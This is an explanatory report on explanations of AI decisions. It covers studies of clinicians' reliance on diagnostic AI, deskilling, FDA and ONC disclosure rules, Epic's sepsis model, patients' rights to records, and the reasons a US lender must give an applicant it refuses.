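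| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points. Written reasons look best in the last column only because the model was usually right. If the model had been right half the time, people would have lost about 3.9 points with written reasons and 3.0 points with the prediction and confidence alone.

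In the second part of the experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name a skin disease from a photograph. They were less easily misled by wrong advice. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they resisted incorrect explanations, and that written reasons improved their accuracy less than any other form of evidence did. Seeing only the prediction and its confidence helped them most.

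The doctors may have seemed resistant partly because the task was hard. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong suggestions could overturn few correct answers. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the effect of persuasive explanations decreases with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

Written reasons seemed more useful in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.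 Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

But GPT-4 itself was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where all three kinds of advice were equally correct, and found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They note that this restriction also removed the cases where AI advice made the most difference, so the result doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless.

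Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list 80.0% of the time. They followed the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with little or no explanation. These comparisons are rough because the kinds of advice were wrong about different cases.

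A language model can also cite sources, which should make its answers easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

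The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones, mostly when a citation looked convincing. When the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. A doctor who already doubted an answer might have been more likely to judge a passage supportive of the AI. Still, no citation can have shown that a wrong answer was right. A passage can describe the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and Chanda and colleagues found that doctors didn't reliably notice when that fact was missing.

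### Recording one's own reading first

A hospital can also have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the score, so that they have something to compare it with. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, both doctors and untrained people did worse on cases the model got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) reports that requiring an independent judgement first can reduce over-reliance. It suggests that an explanation seen early may draw attention to evidence that fits the model's answer.

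Recording an answer before seeing the AI's does not always keep doctors from giving up a correct one. The doctors in the citation experiment all answered first, yet they abandoned 15 of the 23 correct answers described above when a citation seemed to support the AI. Answering first may also make some good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

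Which order is better therefore depends partly on which mistake the clinician is more likely to make. If doctors often fail to think of a rare disease, an early suggestion may help. If the main danger is accepting a false alarm, they should look at the scan first. A hospital can combine the two by showing the score early and the marks later, as the Swedish mammography trial did.

### Why explanations fail, and where they have helped

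An explanation of a wrong score can sound plausible because it describes a real feature. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model classified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma. The language model, asked to explain that prediction, wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can also be asymmetrical. A person who checks only whether the mole is asymmetrical may accept the diagnosis without considering that the mole could be benign.

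Heat maps have a different weakness, because they show which part of an image affected the score but not what the model detected there. If a map highlights the lower part of a lung, the model may have detected an infection, fluid from heart failure, or a mark left by the X-ray machine. A doctor who sees signs of infection there will probably assume that they affected the score. The similar images in the fetal age experiment were meant to convey more than location, but some sonographers found them confusing or noticed that the model's comparisons didn't match how they would estimate age themselves.

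Explanations can also take time to read, though the evidence is mixed. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the brief diagnoses. At 250 words a minute, the extra text would take about half a minute to read, or 50 minutes over 100 scans. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, seeing similar images didn't significantly slow the participants. A doctor under time pressure may skip a long explanation or feel reassured simply because there is one.

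Some explanations make a score look better supported without making it easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

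Still, explanations have improved some decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists assessed possible melanomas both with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to detecting melanoma and recognising harmless moles, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

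Explanations may work better when they are based on concepts clinicians already use. Ud Din and colleagues describe two studies of prostate MRI, each with ten radiologists. In one, the radiologists found heat maps inaccurate and hard to understand. In the other, similar explanations didn't help radiologists detect more tumours. In a third study, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts and scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in other ways, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason their results differed.

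Other favourable results are hard to interpret. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that heat maps raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9%. The radiologists read the scans first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the scans a second time.

A better test includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes one such study, in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But it also found that reassuring explanations and time pressure sometimes led clinicians to rely on AI too much.

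There is less evidence about telling clinicians how uncertain a model is. The primary care doctors in Xu and colleagues' experiment did best with a prediction and a confidence figure, but every group saw the confidence figure, so the experiment didn't measure how much it helped. In the earlier technical tests, low confidence was a better warning of false alarms than heat maps were, so a hospital could use it to decide which cases need a second reader or another test. The hospital would still need another safeguard for cases where the model was wrong despite high confidence.

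### Whether routine use weakens unaided skill

A clinician needs an independent opinion to override a score, and clinicians who always work with AI get less practice at forming one. This matters particularly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on live video of the bowel. If the software misses a polyp, it displays no mark or explanation, so the endoscopist has to find the polyp without help.

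In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (795 procedures) to 22.4% (648 procedures), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. AI exposure was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

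The study was observational, so the fall may have had other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced AI, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that a doctor with more than 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker adds that an endoscopy department underwent major changes during the study.

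A change in how endoscopists search could still harm patients, even if they recognise polyps as well as before. In a letter responding to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI and mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. They suggest that some endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. If that habit persisted when the software was off, they could detect fewer polyps.

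Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, give a more favourable interpretation. When software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as inspecting the whole bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The study measured detection without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors using the software also became worse at noticing polyps it missed.

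Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials. They also suggested that existing trials of colonoscopy software may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because endoscopists in the comparison group may have lost some of their unaided skill through earlier use of AI.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that endoscopists maintained their detection performance. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. The study was also observational, however, so the question of deskilling remains open.

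Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the software turned off. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, patients examined during that practice would lose the benefit. Hospitals could avoid this by using simulations or recorded procedures for some of the practice, although a recording can't test how well a doctor moves the camera to search the bowel.

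## What can regulators, hospitals and patients inspect in a diagnostic system?

Suppose a company makes software that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. The company knows whose X-rays it used for training and where the software performs badly. The FDA learns part of this before the product goes on sale, and a hospital that buys it usually learns less. The radiologist may see only a score and a heat map, and the patient may see only the radiologist's report.

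| Information | FDA | Hospital | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Company's application | Labelling | Public summary |
| Training and test patients | Company's application | Public summary or contract | Public summary, if it covers them |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Company's application, if tested | Contract or the hospital's own tests | Public summary, if it covers this |
| Known failures | Application and incident reports | Labelling and its own incidents | Published incident reports |
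| Changes to the model | Advance plan or new application | Notices from the company | Usually nothing |
| Log of one case | Only in an investigation | Its own records, if it keeps them | A copy on request, if the hospital has one |

### What the FDA sees and publishes

A company usually brings a diagnostic system to the US market by showing the FDA that it is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. The FDA then normally publishes a summary, which must describe the device, its intended use, how it compares with the earlier product and, if the company relied on tests, brief test results. The regulation doesn't specifically require the summary to report accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity, so a buyer may find only an overall figure.

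An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the company tests its software on 200 patients with pneumonia and it detects 180 of them, or 90%. If 20 of the patients are over 85 and the software detects only 12 of those, its detection rate is 60% in that group and 93% among everyone else. Because the over-85 group has only 20 patients, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A hospital that treats many very old people therefore needs to know both the detection rate and the number of patients in each group. Even large trials can lack data on some patient characteristics. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, did not record ethnicity.

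The software may also change after the FDA reviews it. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a company's plan for future changes, and the company can then release updates that fit the plan without a new application. A hospital may therefore be running a version that performs differently from the one in the public summary.

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes many of these reports. But when a network misses a case of pneumonia, the error doesn't look like a malfunction, and doctors may blame a difficult X-ray, so a lack of incident reports is weak evidence that a diagnostic model works well.

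### Which software needs no FDA review

Some software that helps with diagnosis never goes through this process. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a product has to meet four conditions, which in outline are:

- It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
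- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional or supports their decisions.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

The pneumonia software fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well the company explains its scores. Congress based this condition on the type of data, so even a network that a radiologist could follow step by step would need FDA review if it analysed X-rays. The exemption also excludes software for patients or caregivers.

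The fourth condition is harder to apply. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic because a laboratory found a particular bacterium and a guideline names the drug for it. A doctor can look up both facts and reach the same conclusion without the program. But suppose a neural network uses 200 items from a patient's record to calculate a 71% probability of infection. The doctor can check the items but can't trace how the network got 71% from them.

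According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the company developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor could use this information to judge whether the network suits a patient, but not to find out why it gave that patient a score of 71%.

The condition also concerns what the software is meant to make possible, which may differ from what happens on a ward. In the experiments described earlier, doctors often followed wrong advice even when they were given an explanation.

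On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger, note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency didn't seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated January 29 and supersedes the January 6 version.

The most important change affects software that gives only one recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says the new version more explicitly permits such software under the third condition. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some products that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. The first and fourth conditions are in the statute, so the agency can't remove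 them by guidance. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift.

The rough comparison by Spitzer and colleagues provides no evidence that a list of options is safer than a single recommendation, even though a list reminds the doctor of alternatives.

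### What health-record vendors must disclose, until December 28

Many predictive tools reach doctors through electronic health record software, which may display a patient's risk of developing an infection or returning to hospital. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

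Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024), covers who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients and users, its known risks, and situations where clinicians shouldn't use it. Vendors must describe the patients in the training data, report the tool's accuracy and fairness, and explain how they monitor and update it. They must also analyse and reduce each tool's risks.

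These requirements had large gaps. Vendors could mark 11 of the 31 facts as unavailable, including how the tool was tested on outside data, how accurate and fair it was there, how it performed on the hospital's own patients, and whether it had improved their health. A vendor could therefore comply while giving a hospital accuracy figures based only on data from the same source as the training data.

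All 31 facts describe the tool in general, so none explains why it gave a particular patient a high score. Vendors only had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", so hospitals decided whether to tell patients anything.

In late 2025, ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish the disclosure and risk-management requirements. The office explained that vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. It also had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at the information, or that the requirements had led any hospital to remove a poor algorithm. It had once estimated that better choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it saw no sign of such benefits. Finally, it accepted the vendors' complaint that competitors without certification didn't have to meet the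 same requirements.

ONC's final rule, adopted in October 2026, completely removes the disclosure and risk-management requirements for predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It also cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, so the requirements remain in force until then.

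ONC's point about bedside use is probably right, but clinicians were not the only intended readers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters said the main readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety. Such a team might use the information once, to reject a product, and leave no public record of doing so. The requirements were also only about a year old when ONC proposed to drop them. The lack of public evidence therefore shows only that nobody had demonstrated a benefit, not that there was none.

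From December 28, a hospital that wants the same facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 at purchase and with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small one may have less bargaining power. Many tools in health records fall outside FDA review. For those, the main remaining federal safeguard is a rule against discrimination. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

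### How a hospital found a problem in Epic's sepsis model

A vendor's disclosed figures can still mislead a hospital. Epic Systems, a large health-record company, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, more than half of US hospitals used the model.

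Epic reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an area under the curve of 63%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

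Much of the difference came from how each side decided when sepsis began. Epic's developers used the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the model's score rises at 12:15. The score agrees with the diagnosis but comes too late to help the doctor make it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted.

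Explanations of single scores might have given a clue. If the model had taken antibiotic orders as inputs, for instance, an explanation could have shown that one was a main reason for a high score. But the hospital needed the records of thousands of patients, including the times of scores and treatments, to measure how much useful warning the model gave.

A pooled analysis of several studies, reported by TechTarget, also found that Epic's models were less accurate on average than the company had claimed. For three of them, including the sepsis model, average accuracy fell below the range in which Epic had expected the true figure to lie. The University of Michigan reports that the sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Hospitals with many high-risk patients could therefore be getting the least reliable scores.

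Hospitals also chose their own cut-offs, so the same score could trigger an alert at one hospital but not at another. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Epic responded to a critical study by saying that the study had tested a higher cut-off than most customers used, and that a lower one would have produced earlier alerts. That is a fair objection to the study's timing figures, but a lower cut-off also produces more false alarms. TechTarget reports that raising the cut-off reduced false alarms but caused the model to miss too many cases and made late detection worse.

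### What has changed since

Epic told Becker's in June 2022 that it had changed the model to improve its accuracy and make its alerts more meaningful. It later released a second version, but two county emergency departments were still using version 1 in 2023. Anyone reading about a model's accuracy therefore needs to check which version the figures describe and which one the hospital runs.

More recently, Wong and colleagues tested a new sepsis prediction model on current patients at four large US health systems. It was better at separating patients with sepsis from those without, but its performance varied widely between institutions. It also produced many alerts, and only a low share of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

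A model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 24 of them along with 10% of the other 970. Of its 121 alerts, only 24, or about 20%, are correct. A doctor who receives an alert should know what share of alerts are correct, and only the hospital can calculate that share for its own patients and cut-off.

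Responsibility for monitoring is also moving to hospitals. ONC's requirements made vendors describe how they monitored their tools, but allowed vendors to mark results from local data as unavailable. Once the requirements end, a vendor that isn't subject to FDA rules may have no federal duty to monitor a tool after selling it. A hospital whose staff have the time and skill can run new software in the background before clinicians see its scores, compare those scores with patients' later diagnoses, and repeat the test after each update.

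### What a hospital needs to record about one case

Group results can show that a model has a problem, but someone investigating a single missed diagnosis needs a record made at the time. For the chest X-ray software, this would include the image, the software version, the score, the cut-off and any marks on the screen. It would also show whether the radiologist recorded an opinion before seeing the score, and what they finally decided. Without the version number, the hospital might rerun the X-ray on updated software and get a score that nobody saw during the original diagnosis.

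ONC's regulation contains a partial model for such a log. Certified software must let users give feedback on alerts based on published evidence, and export a record of the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement, which the 2025 proposal left in place, doesn't cover predictive tools, even though it is harder for a doctor to work out why one of those raised an alarm.

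Records of overruled decisions are particularly useful. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which software helped decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians raised the figure to 84% on review, so they reversed about 58% of the cases that the software hadn't approved. The pilot concerned payment, not diagnosis, but a hospital could similarly calculate how often doctors override a diagnostic system's alerts. A high rate might mean that the doctors were mistaken rather than the software, so the hospital would also have to check what happened to the patients.

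### What patients can find out

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer. The patient asks why the computer thinks so, and the radiologist can offer only the score and a heat map.

Ankolekar argues that patients usually need something other than an account of how the algorithm works. A useful explanation could cover the system's recommendation and the decision it applies to, its confidence level and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and the alternatives. Hospitals could then check after the appointment whether patients can explain these points. The article is a commentary, so its list is a proposal to test rather than a finding about what most patients want. It also says that existing explanations tend to reflect the priorities of developers and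 regulators, and recommends designing new ones with patients.

One reason to keep explanations short is that between 22% and 58% of people in the European Union report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, according to Ankolekar. Another is that too much technical detail can lead patients to defer to the doctor. The radiologist could instead say, "Of 100 nodules with scores like yours at this hospital, about 60 turned out to be cancer." The 60 is invented. The hospital can give a real figure only if it has followed up its own cases, and that figure might be well below 87% if the software is poorly calibrated there.

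The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers a listed group of high-risk systems that leaves out most diagnostic devices, so Ankolekar overstates the law in writing that the act gives patients a legal basis for demanding explanations of medical AI. The right to meaningful information about an automated decision's logic is in Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's data protection law, not in Article 22, where Ankolekar places it. Ankolekar is right that the data protection law offers less when a doctor makes the final decision.

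### What patients can do with the information

In the United States, patients can request a copy of the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. Hospitals have had 30 days to respond, with a possible extension. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a final rule issued in November 2026 sets a 15-day deadline. The right covers only information the hospital already holds, so patients can ask for a diagnostic system's score if the hospital kept it with their records, but the hospital doesn't have to recover a score it never saved or produce a new explanation.

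The most practical use of the records is often to get a second opinion. A patient can take the original images to another radiologist, who doesn't need to know how the software works to look for a tumour. The second radiologist should preferably read the images before seeing the score. If the two radiologists disagree, the patient has a reason to ask for another test, although the disagreement doesn't show which of them is right.

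A patient can also ask the hospital to correct a mistake in their record. Suppose a risk model used a family history of cancer that belongs to someone else. The patient can have the history corrected and ask the doctor to run the model again, though the right to correct a record doesn't include a right to a new score. The hospital can refuse a correction if it believes the record is accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. A score is harder to correct than a family history, because if the software returned 87%, the record of that score is accurate even if the patient has no cancer.

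Patients can complain to the hospital or to a regulator. The US health department's civil rights office handles complaints about discrimination and refused access to records, and the FDA accepts reports of suspected faults in medical devices. A patient who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to report a fault in it, so patients' reports can't reveal many errors unless hospitals tell patients about the software.

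## What must a US lender tell an applicant it refuses?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a US lender that refuses an application for credit to give specific reasons, whether the lender relied on a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer's judgement. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, religion, age and other characteristics. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes, contains the detailed rules.

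The reasons a lender gives are meant to expose discrimination and to help applicants improve their credit or correct the lender's mistakes. They work better for correcting mistakes than for exposing discrimination, because discrimination can often be seen only by comparing many decisions.

### What the notices must contain

A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send its decision. It can include its reasons in the adverse action notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them, which the applicant must do within 60 days.

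A US lender must give an applicant it refuses specific reasons, including the principal ones, and they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This standard comes from Regulation B and its official interpretations, as quoted in CFPB (2024), a circular that the agency has since withdrawn. The interpretations add that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers, notes in a letter to a congressional committee that a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or write that the applicant's score was too low (NCLC, 2026).

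The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing credit account or worsens its terms, unless it does the same to all or nearly all accounts in that class.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies if the lender used a report from a credit bureau or similar company. Lenders often combine the disclosures in one letter, but the two laws require different information.

| | ECOA | FCRA |
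|---|---|---|
| Who must send it | Lenders | Anyone who acts on a consumer report, including landlords and employers |
| Reasons for the decision | The principal reasons | None |
| Credit score, if the lender used one | Not required | The score and the key factors that lowered it |
| Source of the data | Not required | The reporting company's name, address and telephone number |
| Access to the file | Not required | A free copy, if the person asks within 60 days |

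The official interpretations state that listing the key factors behind a credit score doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), because those factors may have little to do with the refusal. Suppose high card balances lowered an applicant's credit score, but the lender refused the loan because the applicant's income was too small. The lender would have to give income as the principal reason, even if it also listed the card balances as a key factor in the score.

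ECOA covers only credit. A landlord who rejects a tenant, or a bank that refuses to open a current account, has to send the FCRA notice if a consumer report contributed to the decision, but doesn't have to explain the decision. Some people get no notice at all. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had improperly frozen or closed, largely because of an automated fraud detection system. NCLC wants Congress to give people the right to know the reasons for these decisions too, and to dispute those reasons.

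### How a lender turns a score into reasons

Lenders usually write a stock sentence for each factor and give it a number, called a reason code. Software picks the codes for each refused applicant and prints the matching sentences.

With a scorecard, the software can compare the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark. Suppose a scorecard gives safer applicants more points, and the lender requires 170 points.

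| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with limits | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Late payments | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 38 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 38 | 42 |
| Total | 110 | 173 | 180 |

The applicant's largest shortfall against people who only just passed was 25 points, on card balances. Against all applicants, it was 30 points, on late payments. The official interpretations allow a lender to use either benchmark, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. The main reason therefore depends on the comparison group, as it did for the two-mark applicant earlier. Here the lender could list all four factors, but a model with dozens of inputs will have more possible reasons than the letter has room for, and the benchmark can determine which ones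 the applicant sees.

A lender that uses a neural network or a large tree-based model first needs a feature attribution. It then discards the inputs that helped the applicant, groups related inputs among the rest, ranks them and looks up their reason codes. Each of these later steps can introduce a mistake, even if the attribution is faithful.

Grouping inputs can change their ranking. Suppose a late payment added 6 percentage points to an applicant's default risk, while three inputs about credit cards added 4, 4 and 3. The late payment comes first if the software ranks the inputs separately, but if it groups the card inputs, they come first with 11 points.

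A stock sentence can also give an applicant a false reason. A network may assign a higher risk both to people with many credit cards and to people with none. If the lender has attached the sentence "Too many credit cards" to that input, an applicant with no cards will be told they have too many. A scorecard can have the same fault, but its designers can read every rule and write a sentence for each.

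If a lender sends borderline applications to a loan officer who then refuses them, the official interpretations require the lender to give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's assessment. Software that derives reasons only from the model will omit the officer's reasons.

In 2022, FinRegLab, a research organisation, and researchers at Stanford published tests of explanation tools from seven companies, along with some open-source tools, on lending models. Some tools reliably identified inputs that drove refusals, even for complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. This is good evidence that a lender can use a complex model and still find the main reasons for a refusal. However, a lender can't assume that its own tool is reliable, and even when the tool identifies the right input, the reason given to the applicant may be worded incorrectly.

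### Vague and usable reasons

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. If the real reason isn't listed, the lender breaks the law by ticking the closest one, and must instead change the form or write the real reason under "other".

The first three cases below follow examples in CFPB's 2023 circular on the sample forms, with illustrative wording for the usable reasons.

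| What led to the decision | Vague or wrong reason | Usable reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lender counted only references from banks | Insufficient credit references | Insufficient bank references |
| The model penalised the applicant's profession | Income insufficient for amount requested | Your occupation as a seasonal fishing guide |
| The model penalised shopping at pawn shops | Purchasing history | Purchases at pawn shops in May and June |
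| The file showed a late payment | Score below our minimum | Payment 60 days late on a car loan |

The pawn-shop case resembles a real one from 2008, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer told only "purchasing history" can't guess which purchases mattered, and few people would expect a night club to affect their credit.

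A reason can meet the legal standard and still be hard for the applicant to use. The official interpretations let a lender write "length of residence" without saying it was too short. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor relates to the risk of default, how much it mattered or what would have changed the decision.

In its letter to the two-mark applicant, the lender could probably use the sample form's wording, "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". This distinguishes a missed payment from high debt, but it doesn't identify the account. If the letter named the company, the month and the credit bureau, an applicant who had never borrowed from that company would see the error at once. Otherwise the applicant has to order the credit file to find it.

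There seems to be little published research on whether refused applicants understand their notices or can use them. Lenders could test this cheaply by sending the fuller wording to randomly chosen refused applicants and counting how many find an error or later qualify for credit.

### Whether a complex model excuses a vague notice

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate explanation by arguing that its technology is too complicated to understand. In Circular 2023-03, the agency applied the same reasoning to the checklist of sample reasons.

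The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), lists both by name. The agency gave general reasons for the withdrawal. It wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) also reports. NCLC still described both circulars as rescinded in its August 2026 letter.

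Withdrawing the circulars didn't change a lender's legal duty. NCLC (2025) points out that ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretations stayed the same, and that the CFPB didn't criticise the content of any particular circular. The circulars were never binding, and a court that finds their reasoning persuasive can still adopt it.

The law requires a lender to give accurate reasons for a refusal and has no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone therefore can't send a lawful notice, and has to find a better explanation method or use another model.

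The CFPB is now less likely to act. While the review lasts, it doesn't intend to prioritise enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, and it has said it will limit its enforcement to what statutes require. Other federal agencies and the states can still bring cases. A refused applicant can also sue under ECOA for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, though few people will go to court over a vaguely worded letter.

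Applicants have less power to enforce the FCRA notice requirement. According to NCLC, many courts have read a 2003 amendment as ending people's right to sue a company that fails to send the notice. The Federal Reserve listed mistakes in these notices among the top consumer compliance violations its bank examiners found in 2022.

### Why accurate reasons can hide discrimination

Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people. It refuses 300 of the Black applicants and 150 of the white ones, all because they have lived too briefly at their current address. All 450 letters give the correct reason, but none reveals that the lender refused Black applicants twice as often. A model that never receives an applicant's race also can't produce a reason code for race.

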